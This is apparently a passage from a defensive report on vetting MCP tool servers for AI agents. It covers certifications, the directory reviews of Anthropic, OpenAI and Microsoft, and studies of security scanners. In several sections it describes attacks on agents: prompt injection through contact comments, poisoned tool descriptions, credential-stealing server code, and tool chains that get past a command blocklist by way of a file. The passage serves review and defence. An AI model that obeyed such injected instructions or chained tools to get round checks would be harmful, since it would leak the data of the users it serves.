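On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

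Combining the two makes sense for an agent's vendor. AIUC-1 includes attacks on the agent but takes only weeks, while a SOC 2 Type II examination covers months of the company's routines, such as removing former employees' access. A customer of the AI assistant would get evidence about both the agent's resistance to attack and the company's routines. The combination is much less useful for the customer-records server, because the joint review is still about AI agents. An auditor would examine the server only if the vendor had included it in the SOC 2 system description or within the boundary of a certified agent.

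Only a licensed CPA firm can sign the SOC 2 part, but such a firm can also qualify as an AIUC-1 auditor. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. A buyer should find out who signed each part and ask for the full SOC 2 report, since a certificate would not show the exceptions.

The reviewers may be independent of the agent's vendor, but they, the AICPA and AIUC all gain if more vendors buy the joint product. The AICPA's members can sell more work to existing clients. AIUC gets more certified agents to insure, and the support of the AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria.

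### The proposed SOC 2 criteria

The AICPA published draft new trust services criteria in October 2026, so older statements that it has proposed nothing on AI are out of date. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft merges overlapping criteria, removes some, and adds requirements in areas that need more attention. New points of focus cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), training data, automated decisions, and telling people when AI has produced an output.

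In the proposed criteria, as in the current ones, points of focus are guidance and not separate requirements. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion as a whole. A vendor could therefore receive a favourable opinion under the proposed criteria without any control specifically for prompt manipulation.

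This is especially likely for a tool server. The customer-records server runs no language model, because the model is part of the sales company's assistant. If the auditor asked about prompt manipulation, the vendor could reply that injected instructions cannot manipulate its software. The auditor might accept this answer, although the server passes strangers' comments to a model that is vulnerable to such instructions. The points on training data and model monitoring would not apply. The new guidance is likely to matter more in reports on the assistant's maker.

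The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may use them earlier. If the customer-records vendor keeps its July-to-June year and each engagement starts with the year, the first engagement required to use the new criteria would start in July 2028, and the sales company would not see the report until the second half of 2029. The sales company could ask the vendor to adopt the criteria early.

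A second proposal might help the sales company more. In November 2026 the AICPA asked for comments on new criteria for system descriptions, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). The vendor's description left out the tool server, and criteria for testing controls can't help with a server the auditor never examined. KPMG lists the system description among the parts of a SOC report that a company's use of AI may affect. A description could still omit the tool server if the final criteria cover only the vendor's own use of AI, since the AI that calls the server belongs to the customer. Buyers of these services could raise this in their comments.

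### ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001

Vendors outside the US often offer an ISO certificate instead of a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for management systems, which are the policies and routines a company uses to find and manage risks.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | How the company manages information security | How the company manages the AI it develops or uses |
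| Method | A certification body audits the management system | The same, with attention to AI risks and the life cycle of AI systems |
| Duration | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| Bearing on a tool server | Indirect evidence about access, suppliers and incidents, if the server is in scope | Little if the server runs no AI model, more for the maker of the assistant |

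Outside bodies accredit the firms that issue ISO 42001 certificates, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors. The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, so that market is also young. Zeltser recommends checking whether an agent's vendor has both AIUC-1 and ISO 42001 certificates, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO 42001 covers the management around it.

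An ISO certificate is a short document that states the scope of the audit but doesn't include test results. If the customer-records vendor's certificate covers "development and support of the web application", the sales company has the same problem as with the SOC 2 report. For ISO 27001, the company can also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the security controls it has adopted and justifies any it has left out.

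If the sales company holds its own ISO 27001 certificate, the assistant falls under the company's controls. Speakeasy, which sells software for controlling agents, argues that the existing standard already covers agents, and that a company should list each one as an asset, manage its identity and monitor it as an application. Speakeasy quotes an unnamed security executive whose company found gaps in its AI controls during a recent assessment. The company did not have to report the gaps this year but expects to have to next year.

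## What directory operators check

SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates mostly describe how a vendor runs its company. A directory operator connects to the tool server and reads what it offers to agents. A listing is therefore more specific evidence about the server, but the check behind it may be only an automatic scan.

### How a server enters Anthropic's directory

Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a remote server, although in a company account only an owner can do so. Anthropic describes a process that would go roughly like this for the customer-records vendor:

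1. The vendor enters the server's address in a web portal, which downloads the tool list and flags any tool without a title or annotations.
2. It writes the public listing, names a support contact and explains how users log in.
3. It states whether the API behind the server is its own, a partner's that it may use, or a third party's that it doesn't control.
4. It confirms that it has run every tool itself, and agrees to seven policy statements on subjects such as prompt injection and financial transactions.
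5. Anthropic scans the submission automatically for policy compliance and, by default, lists the server with the label "Community".
6. If the server is flagged as highly useful to Claude users, Anthropic may escalate it to a slower review for the label "Verified". A reviewer then asks for a test login and tries each tool.

Vendors cannot apply for the Verified label, because an automated assessment picks the candidates. It selects for usefulness rather than risk, so a server with few users and very sensitive records may never get more than the scan.

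Much of the process relies on what the developer reports. Anthropic doesn't require proof that the developer owns the server's domain. The portal also doesn't accept test logins, so probably nobody at Anthropic has used the tools of a Community server that requires an account, unless a person happened to review the submission. If `search_contacts` returned other companies' contacts, the scan might be unable to detect this.

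### Grounds for rejection

Anthropic applies the same criteria to every listed server, whatever its label. The main reasons for rejection are:

- **Reading and writing in one tool.** The combined `manage_contacts` tool would fail, even if its description explained which operations were safe.
- **Missing annotations.** Each tool needs a title and the applicable read-only or destructive annotation.
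- **Descriptions that steer the model.** A description may not contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or tell Claude to do something unrelated, such as adding a weather forecast to every reply.
- **Someone else's API.** The server must call the developer's own API or one it legitimately passes on.
- **Money transfers.** Anthropic doesn't accept servers that move money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets.

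Because of the ban on money transfers, a company that wants its agent to make payments will usually have to add a server by its address, without any review by Anthropic, even though payment tools need review more than most tools do.

### Verified, Community and Custom

| Label | What Anthropic has done | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and found that the server met the directory policy at the time | A checkmark |
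| Community | Screened the server but not reviewed it in depth | The label, and a reminder before connecting |
| Custom | Nothing, because a user or account owner entered the address | A custom connector |

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified servers as reviewed "for quality and security". The current version replaces "security" with "compatibility" and adds that verification is not a security audit. The label affects a few features; for example, only a Verified server can show embedded websites inside Claude. But once a user connects a Community server, its tools have the same access as any others.

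If a vendor moves a server listed in the directory to a new address, existing connections keep working, but Claude labels them as custom. Vendors may also list a restricted version of a server and give large customers a second address with wider permissions, which Anthropic supports. For example, the directory might list the customer-records server with only `search_contacts`, while the vendor's account manager sends the sales company a different address that offers all three tools. Anthropic has not reviewed the server at that address, so the company should compare the two servers before relying on the listing.

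Anthropic warns users that a developer can change a server's tools "at any time", whatever the label. A vendor that wants to add a `delete_contact` tool only has to update its server. An earlier version of this guidance, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, added that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would find the new tools at its next connection. Anthropic's directory policy mentions "ongoing reviews" but gives no timetable.

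Changes to the listing page are more tightly controlled than changes to the tools. According to Anthropic, a reviewer must approve a new description, icon or displayed tool name. The page can therefore omit a tool that agents are already using, so a reviewer at the sales company should read the tool list from the server instead.

### OpenAI's review

OpenAI lists tool servers as part of plugins, packages that can also contain written instructions for the model. It requires more proof of identity than Anthropic does. The developer must verify a personal or business name, and OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a test in which the developer publishes a code from OpenAI on the server's domain. An attacker with a look-alike domain could pass this test but would also need a verified name to publish under.

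The developer supplies a demonstration account, a video, five requests that the plugin should fulfil and three that it should not. For the customer-records server, one of the five might be "Find the bakery's phone number", and one of the three might be "Delete all my contacts". OpenAI's review team can then try these requests.

These tests help find broken tools but are weak evidence of security. The vendor writes both the requests and the expected results, and is unlikely to include a contact whose comments contain instructions to the agent. A reviewer with only one demonstration account also can't tell whether one customer can read another's contacts.

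OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists common reasons for rejection, including failed test cases and annotations that don't match a tool's behavior. OpenAI also rejects a server that returns personal data its privacy policy doesn't mention. If a `search_contacts` tool returned a bakery's phone number with an internal session number and a login token, the vendor would have to remove the session number and the token.

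OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* overlap with Anthropic's rules. The guidelines forbid money transfers, unofficial connectors to other companies' services, tool names such as `best` and `official`, and text that leads the model to prefer one plugin over another. Plugins also may not collect health records, government identity numbers, payment card data or passwords, so a vendor whose contact records include passport numbers would conflict with this rule.

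OpenAI also forbids general-purpose tools that look up and run operations the developer has not listed separately. Without this rule, a developer could submit one harmless-looking `run_operation` tool and decide after the review what it does.

### Changes after OpenAI's approval

OpenAI scans published servers daily and compares their tools with the definitions it has stored. Suppose a vendor adds `delete_contact`, rewrites the description of `search_contacts` and removes `send_email` on the same day. The next scan removes `send_email` from ChatGPT. `delete_contact` becomes available only if it passes automated checks, and the model still receives the old description of `search_contacts` until the new one passes.

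This is a form of pinning in which the directory operator's software approves the changes. A newly poisoned description must pass the checks before it reaches the model, whereas a server listed in Anthropic's directory can change its descriptions without resubmission. Like other forms of pinning, this one cannot detect a change in the program behind a tool, because OpenAI stores only the tool's definition.

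OpenAI was previously stricter about changes. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez asked why a small edit to a tool description had not appeared in ChatGPT, and was told that every such change needed a new version and another review. Developers now avoid that delay and can correct a misleading description quickly, but a change can reach users without a person having looked at it.

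### What a ChatGPT administrator can restrict

The sales company can set its own limits on a listed server. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes these settings, though not all of them exist for every app or plan:

- whether staff can use the server at all (new ones generally start switched off on the Enterprise and Edu plans, and switched on for Business)
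- which roles can use it
- which reading and writing tools are available, and whether tools added later become available automatically
- which email domains staff may use for the accounts they connect
- whether ChatGPT asks before every action, only before changes, or only before riskier actions

The setting for new tools matters most after approval. If the company disables new actions, its staff can't use `delete_contact` even after the tool passes OpenAI's checks. The setting doesn't cover changes to the description of a tool the company already allows.

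Administrators can also restrict what the model enters in a tool's fields. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) gives the example of an email tool that can write only to addresses in an approved domain. This would stop an injected instruction from making the model email the customer list to a stranger. The restriction suits internal email better than sales email, because the company's customers have addresses in hundreds of domains, and many use the same public mail services an attacker would use.

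The restrictions don't apply everywhere the server is used. Workspace Agents, which staff can build inside ChatGPT, have their own settings for actions and approvals, and the controls on custom servers in ChatGPT don't directly apply to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An administrator who blocks `send_email` in ordinary conversations should check these products separately.

OpenAI "does not vet or certify" custom servers, which companies add themselves, but it screens their prompts and blocks known malicious domains. It also says that an administrator must approve new or modified tools on a custom server before anyone can use them. A custom server may therefore give the sales company more control over later changes than a server listed in the directory, but the company has to do the initial review itself.

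### Microsoft's two routes

Microsoft offers developers two ways to reach users of its Copilot assistant. The first is a certification programme adapted from an older one for software connectors. Publishers must have a verified business and own or control the server they submit. Microsoft validates the package automatically, then tests each tool by hand and reviews security, permissions and record-keeping. If a tool acts on users' data or contains AI, Microsoft also tries unusual and adversarial scenarios, and the publisher must fix any unsafe behaviour before approval.

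For the customer-records server, an adversarial scenario could be the enquiry-form comment that gives the agent instructions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises such a test in its listing criteria. However, Microsoft is more lenient about logins, accepting a fixed key or a username and password, while Anthropic requires OAuth for any server with a login.

A publisher must resubmit a certified server when adding tools or making significant changes. Microsoft also monitors certified servers for security problems and policy violations. It doesn't say how often it does this, or whether it would notice a changed description that the publisher failed to report.

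The second route leads to a gallery of connectors for Copilot. Microsoft admits only developers who have a contact in its business development team and have signed a legal agreement. It enables only search and fetch tools, so it would enable `search_contacts` but not `update_contact` or `send_email`. An administrator at each customer must then approve the connector.

Limiting a tool server to reading data prevents whole classes of harm, such as an agent overwriting phone numbers. It doesn't prevent data theft if the same agent can send the data out with another company's email tool.

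Microsoft is more demanding about servers that its own staff use. Before approving one, it checks that the server has a list of its software components, looks for outdated dependencies and passwords left in the code, and confirms that the server can send data only to approved addresses. Its published certification steps for outside developers don't include the component list or the code check. An employer with sensitive data might reasonably copy Microsoft's internal checks and treat the certificate as a starting point.

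### Salesforce's security review

Salesforce, which sells customer-records software, runs a marketplace called AgentExchange with a formal security review. According to Salesforce's *ISVforce Guide*, the company's product security team tries to find vulnerabilities in a partner's product. Before that, the partner tests the product and then supplies a test environment and documentation.

Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* calls the review "black-box" and time-limited. Black-box testers work from outside and see only how the product responds. The review team doesn't promise to find every type of flaw or to list every instance. If it finds one search field in which text can alter a database query, Salesforce expects the partner to check every other field for the same mistake, rerun the required scanning tools and resubmit the product with the new scan reports.

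A security test comes much closer to the sales company's own checks than a functional test does. A functional tester enters "bakery" to confirm that the bakery's phone number comes back, while a security tester enters database code in the same field to check that nothing comes back.

Salesforce acknowledges that its review has limits. A pass means that the partner fixed any flaws that a skilled team found in limited time. Salesforce's *Pass the AgentExchange Security Review* (2023) requires the review for managed packages, which customers install in their Salesforce accounts, and for products that use certain Salesforce APIs. Salesforce says more than 30 companies, including PayPal and Stripe, have committed to listing MCP servers. Buyers should ask whether a company's review covered its MCP server or only an older product.

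### The official MCP Registry

The project behind MCP runs the MCP Registry, an open catalogue of servers. According to Anthropic, the registry requires publishers to prove they own their domain with a DNS record or a file at a fixed address. If the customer-records server is listed there under the vendor's domain, the reviewer has good evidence that the vendor published the entry. Proof of domain ownership doesn't show whether the server checks tokens, keeps its customers' data separate or describes its tools accurately. Other directories and customers have to check those things themselves.

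Anthropic's directory is independent of the registry, so publishing a server in one doesn't add it to the other. Their checks complement each other a little, since the registry establishes who controls a server's name, which Anthropic doesn't require developers to prove, while Anthropic screens the tools.

### The programmes compared

| Programme | Automated check | Human test | Security testing | SOC 2 | Re-review | Removal |
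|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Community | Policy scan | Some submissions | No in-depth review | Not listed | No resubmission for new tools | Possible if policy problems remain |
| Anthropic, Verified | Policy scan | Each tool | Not a security audit | Not listed | No resubmission for new tools | Possible if policy problems remain |
| OpenAI | Scan of package and tools | Review team can run the developer's test cases | Scan for policy problems | Not listed | Daily automated scan | At any time, with a right of appeal |
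| Microsoft, certification | Package validation | Each tool | Adversarial scenarios for some tools | Not listed | On resubmission, plus monitoring | "Corrective action" |
| Microsoft, gallery | Microsoft validates metadata and technical requirements | Reviewers get a test account | Must meet Microsoft's standards | Not listed | Developer must maintain security | Each customer can withhold approval |
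| Salesforce | Partner supplies scan reports | Product security team | Time-limited search for vulnerabilities | Ask the vendor | After fixes, and otherwise ask Salesforce | Ask Salesforce |

Neither Anthropic's published criteria nor the submission requirements of OpenAI and Microsoft include a SOC 2 Type II report. A vendor can therefore enter these directories without ever having been audited, and the sales company cannot learn from a listing who at the vendor can open the contact database. OpenAI's white paper mentions SOC 2 Type II only for OpenAI's own infrastructure, which does not include the third-party servers that agents send data to.

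In its *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions*, Salesforce only encourages partners to follow "all applicable industry security standards", so a buyer can't infer from a listing that the vendor has a SOC 2 report.

Atlassian, which sells software for planning team projects, makes more use of such documents in its marketplace. It gives an "Enterprise Certified" badge to apps that meet common business needs for compliance, security and privacy. It checks for some of the required documents by automatically searching the vendor's trust centre, a web page where a company publishes its security information. This search can show that a document exists, but not whether it covers the tool server. Atlassian's *RFC-124* also proposed requiring a yearly penetration test by an accredited firm, which would give more direct evidence about the app.

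### What a listing is worth

A listing saves the sales company some work on a few of the eleven checks. In the stricter directories, it helps establish who operates the server. It also makes a mixed tool like `manage_contacts` less likely, and it means that a person or an automated scan has looked for instructions in the tool descriptions. There should also be a support contact. The company still has to test token handling, isolation and input validation, and ask about retention, components and logs, unless a security review covered them.

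A server's popularity in the directory adds very little assurance. Anthropic ranks servers by the number of accounts that have sent them any message in the past 30 days, including accounts whose login never succeeded. A high rank can therefore partly reflect people who tried to connect and failed.

### Open listing or strict entry

Anthropic favours an open directory. It charges no fee, requires no negotiated agreement and says it offers no faster route for preferred companies, so a two-person firm with a good server can reach the same users as a large one. Refusing to list a server wouldn't stop people from using it, since any user with its address can add it as a custom connector. A listed server at least gets a scan, a label and a warning.

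The argument for strict entry is that users trust what a well-known company shows them. Every server in the directory, including Community servers, is automatically eligible for Claude to suggest during a conversation, so a user may connect to an unknown developer's server without having looked for it. Closer review may also come too late, because Anthropic reserves it for servers already proven useful, and a malicious server can do harm with only a few users. Swetha Kumar, a security engineer at Microsoft, warns that "even one misconfigured server can give the AI the keys to your data".

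Strict entry rules also have drawbacks. Microsoft's gallery excludes developers without a business contact and all tools that write data. Users who need an excluded tool may connect to it by address instead, without any review.

Open listing is easier to justify when the users are companies than when they are individuals. In Claude's company plans, an owner has to add a connector before staff can use it, and in chat Claude suggests only connectors that the organisation has added. The sales company can therefore use the directory as a list of candidates and do its own review. A self-employed salesperson with a personal account has nobody to review connectors for her. For such users, Anthropic could keep the directory open but suggest only Verified servers, and it could have people test any tool that sends messages or deletes data before it becomes popular.

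## How well scanners and code analysis detect unsafe servers

Some directories list a server after little more than an automatic scan, and a reviewer can run similar software because several scanners are free. Scanners look for malicious servers, which somebody built or altered to do harm, and vulnerable servers, which contain an unintentional flaw that an attacker could exploit. A scanner that detects one kind well may be nearly useless for the other, and published "risk" figures often mix the two.

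### What a scanner can read

The simplest scanners connect to a server, download its tool list and search the text for suspicious wording. Some use fixed patterns, and others ask a language model to judge the text. *MCP-DPT* (2026), which compares defences for MCP, describes a Cisco scanner that does both. For a hosted server such as the customer-records server, an outsider's scanner can usually read only the tool list.

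A server with a clean description can still run malicious code. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, altered the code of 31 real servers to imitate hacked software packages. They describe how such a package could secretly read stored login details and send them to an attacker while still doing what the user asked.

Other scanners read the source code. Many use taint analysis, which treats everything in a tool's input fields as untrusted and follows it through the program. The scanner raises an alert if untrusted text can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a system command, without passing a check. In the customer-records server, this could reveal that `search_contacts` pastes its search text into a query, but the vendor would have to run the scan.

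A code scanner also has to support the language a server is written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately unsafe servers. The code scanner detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not properly parse JavaScript.

A third type of scanner runs the server in a sandbox and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. In the same test, this method caught all nine servers. King and colleagues found that such records generally improve detection when combined with the tool list and the agent's conversation. But the scanner has to get the server running first. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) reports completed scans for only 35 of 91 real projects, mainly because the others failed to build, start or respond in time. A malicious server can also pass the test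 if its harmful code is delayed, for instance if it steals nothing for the first month. Only the vendor can scan a hosted server this way.

### A test with 120 malicious servers

In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two popular free scanners on malicious servers they had built. They divided the attacks into 12 categories by the part of the server that carries them, such as the start-up command, the tool descriptions, the code or the results. They first tried examples on AI applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, and six of the attacks worked in every trial.

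The researchers then wrote a program that assembles servers from a stock of malicious and harmless parts and used it to make ten malicious servers for each category.

The first scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, detected 4 of the 120, all four with poisoned tool descriptions. It mainly checks descriptions and possible data flows between tools, so it was unlikely to detect malicious code.

The second, AI-Infra-Guard from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses a language model to read a server's code and settings. It caught 63 of the 110 servers in the first eleven categories and did poorly in the twelfth, which concerns ready-made prompts a server offers users. It found malicious start-up code in all ten servers that had it, but caught only two of the ten whose tools returned harmful results and none of the ten that relied on a misleading name or similar information about the server.

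Both scanners also have practical drawbacks. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50 per server, and its results were unstable. mcp-scan has to start a local server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Reviewers should run the scan in a sandbox.

The results are less precise than they look, because the 120 servers share many parts. For example, the ten servers in the malicious start-up command category use only five different commands. The researchers also tested no harmless servers, so they could not measure the rate of false alarms.

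Nobody seems to have repeated this test with newer versions of the two scanners. A newer version of AI-Infra-Guard has since been tested, but on flaws in honest servers, so there is no good evidence that it catches malicious servers more often than the older version did.

### Finding mistakes in honest servers

Scanners do better at finding programming mistakes, particularly when they check their own alerts. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bytebot, a popular program that lets an agent operate a computer. One of its tools for saving files pasted the file's location into a system command that ran with full administrator rights. An attacker who controlled that text could take over the sealed environment in which the program ran. The tool's description did not mention this risk.

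Sun and colleagues' scanner, VIPER-MCP, first uses taint analysis to find such paths and identify the tool involved. A language model then writes requests that might lead an agent to call that tool with harmful input. The scanner tries each request on a test copy of the server, records how far the input got, and revises the request. It reports a flaw only if an attack succeeds.

The researchers scanned 39,884 projects and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. In a comparison with two existing scanners, VIPER-MCP missed 7.7% of flaws and raised no false alarms. The other two missed 63.8% to 73.1% and had false-alarm rates of 24.6% to 43.1%.

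VIPER-MCP had no false alarms largely because it discards any alert it can't turn into a working attack. It also looks for only three types of flaw and doesn't check login, so a server that passes could still give its records to anyone who connects.

### Why two harmless tools can be unsafe together

Suppose the customer-records vendor restricts `send_email` to addresses in the customer records. A reviewer tests the tool and finds that it refuses every other address. The `update_contact` tool edits those records. An injected instruction could make the agent replace the bakery's email address with a stranger's and then send a confidential price list to the new address. Each tool works as described, but `update_contact` can change which addresses `send_email` accepts.

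*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. One tool runs system commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another writes files. An attacker can have the file-writing tool save a forbidden command in a file, then have the command tool run that file. This works because the safety check reads only the request, not the file's contents.

Ordinary code analysis misses such chains because neither tool's code calls the other. The model chooses the order of calls at run time, and data passes between the tools through a file, a database record or the conversation.

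Zha and colleagues built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, to look for these chains:

1. It finds each tool and the code that carries it out. A language model proposes the match, and ordinary software checks it against the source.
2. The model lists where untrusted data can enter each tool and which dangerous operations the tool can perform.
3. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply something the second needs. Software joins the pairs into chains of up to four tools and drops any chain that doesn't lead from untrusted input to a dangerous operation.
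4. The model writes out a possible attack and the effect it should have, which becomes a report.

SCAN-MCP scanned 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, 31% of them about chains of tools. To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce each report's predicted effect on an isolated machine. They confirmed 124 of 150 reports, including 19 of the 20 about chains. When they used only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the attack never worked.

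They also ran four other scanners on the same 100 servers.

| Scanner | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed | Share of all reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| A language model alone | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard 2.6 | 70 of 191 | No reports | 37% |
| Semgrep, a rule-based code scanner | 27 of 141 | No reports | 19% |
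| Cisco's scanner | 0 of 2 | No reports | 0% |

Cisco's scanner ran in a mode that checks whether a tool's code matches its description. It may have had little to find, because an honest developer's mistake doesn't make a description false.

SCAN-MCP still missed 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found, so it caught at most 105 of 148, or 71%. With its filters turned off, SCAN-MCP found 44 more real flaws, but the number of reports rose from 150 to 519. Scanner developers often have to choose between missing flaws and giving reviewers too many alerts.

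The result for chains is promising but rests on a small sample. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers, and the sample included no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, which account for 31% of all chain reports. SCAN-MCP also examines one server at a time, so it would not detect a weather server whose description makes the agent misuse another company's email tool.

Vendors don't always accept responsibility for harm caused by a chain of actions. In one browser-control server, an agent could open an attacker's website, click its upload button and send it a private file from the user's computer. The vendor first told the researchers that this was outside the project's security scope, then fixed it about two weeks later.

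### Are 97% of servers risky, or are most of them fine?

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 different servers and ran existing scanners on them. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct, and the scanners' results were inconsistent with one another.

Two months later, Schipper (2026), the developer of another scanner, published a much more reassuring figure in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*. He reported that his scanner had placed 63% of 74,101 servers in its lowest risk band.

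The figures can differ this much because they depend on what counts as a risk. If one alert from any scanner is enough to count a server as risky, the total rises quickly with the number of scanners. For example, five scanners that each flagged a random half of all servers would together flag about 97% of them (1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97). A grade can instead give minor alerts little weight. More than half of the 45,525 findings from Schipper's scanner were instances of a single code pattern of the lowest severity.

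A good grade is also weak evidence of safety. Schipper's scanner found no risky permissions on 82% of the servers whose tools it had captured. He describes this result as a keyword search finding no keywords. He also points out that many dashboards show the same green mark whether a scanner found nothing or did not check. His scanner had not read the source code of about 7,900 servers. It now marks a server "insufficient evidence" if the server would otherwise get a good grade but its code has not been analysed. This change affected 1,944 servers.

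### Where false alarms come from

Pattern scanners often mistake ordinary instructions for attacks. For *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt scanned 33 local servers with 433 tools. Pattern matching produced 27 flags, and he judged six of them to be genuine concerns. Eight flags were for "prompt injection", but the text only told the model to call one function before another. The customer-records vendor could trigger the same flag by writing "Call `search_contacts` first" in the description of `update_contact`.

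Scanners also raise false alarms on security software, because it contains the phrases it is meant to detect. The developer northecho-dev scanned 1,139 servers for tool poisoning and got seven flags, none of which proved to be an attack. Two of the flags were for security tools whose descriptions listed typical attack phrases.

Language models can read context, but they also raise false alarms. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent reported 17,558 flaws in about 19,000 servers. A second agent removed the obvious errors, which left just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random sample of 2,287 to a different model, which accepted only 438, or 19%. That model may have rejected some real flaws, but it clearly applied a very different standard from the first agent's.

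### Disagreement between scanners

Scanners can disagree widely about which agent skills to flag. A skill is a package of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with programs attached. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged about half of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 82% had a flag from just one scanner.

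Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners check different things. One compares attached files with known malware, while another looks at whether the instructions give the agent too much power. A skill can fail one test and pass the other, so a flag from only one scanner isn't necessarily wrong. Requiring all three scanners to agree would miss many real problems.

More context can settle whether some flagged skills are unsafe. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the skill in each of 2,887 cases flagged by two scanners with the project it came from. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. For example, a program that deletes files looks alarming on its own but normal in a disk-cleaning project. However, an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the researchers checked only 18 projects by hand.

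### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when a scanner catches nearly every malicious server, most of the servers it flags can be harmless, because malicious servers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a directory has 10,000 servers, 1% of them malicious, and that its scanner catches 90% of the malicious servers but also flags half of the harmless ones. The scanner would flag 90 malicious servers and 4,950 harmless ones.

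| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 5,040 | 4,960 | 10,000 |

Of the 5,040 flags, 90 (just under 2%) are correct. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each flag, the directory will spend 1,680 hours finding those 90 servers and will still miss ten other unsafe servers.

In general, if a share *p* of servers is malicious, the scanner catches a share *s* of them and it flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are right is

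*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few malicious servers does. If the scanner caught all 100 malicious servers, still only 2% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90 but flagged just 1% of the harmless servers, it would raise 99 false alarms, and 48% of its flags would be right.

Malicious servers may make up much less than 1% of all servers. Schipper cites a study of 67,057 servers in which a scanner found suspicious descriptions in only 18, or about 0.03%, although it may have missed others. If one server in a thousand were malicious, even the scanner with few false alarms would be right about only 8% of the servers it flagged.

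Programming mistakes are more common than malice, so it is easier for a scanner to be right when it looks for mistakes. SCAN-MCP's 83% therefore does not show that it could detect malicious servers equally well.

The value of a clean result depends on what share of malicious servers the scanner catches. In the example, only 0.2% of unflagged servers are malicious, compared with 1% of all servers. But a scanner that caught 3% of malicious servers, roughly mcp-scan's rate in the 2025 test, would miss 97 of the 100 malicious servers.

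### Using a scan in a review

The sales company is judging only one server, so it can investigate every flag. The reviewer should ask for the exact text or code that caused each one. An instruction to call `search_contacts` first is harmless, but an instruction about another company's email tool is a reason to refuse the server. The server has only three tools, so the reviewer can read every description in a few minutes, whether or not a scanner has flagged anything.

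The vendor can scan the server's code before each release, which the customer can't do. The sales company could ask for the latest results, including which alerts the vendor dismissed and why. It should also ask which scanner the vendor used and whether it supports the server's programming language, because a scanner that can't parse the code may report no problems.

The company has to look for dangerous combinations itself. Three tools form six ordered pairs, which a reviewer can consider one by one. Adding a second server with ten tools raises the number to 156, so the reviewer might start with pairs in which one tool reads outside text or private data and the other sends, changes or deletes something.

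## What live servers and incidents show

Scanner studies mostly examine code and tool descriptions, which may differ from what a vendor actually runs. In two 2026 studies, researchers instead contacted servers on the open internet. Both studies found many servers without a proper login, but their best-known figures, 41% and 92%, measure different things.

### A survey of logins

Zhou and colleagues used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to collect 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers. Their program tried the protocol's opening handshake with each one and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

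Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (41%) offered their tools to anyone, 2,312 (29%) used a fixed key or token, and 2,428 (30%) used OAuth. Many of the open servers are tests or demonstrations with nothing to protect, so leaving a server open isn't always a mistake.

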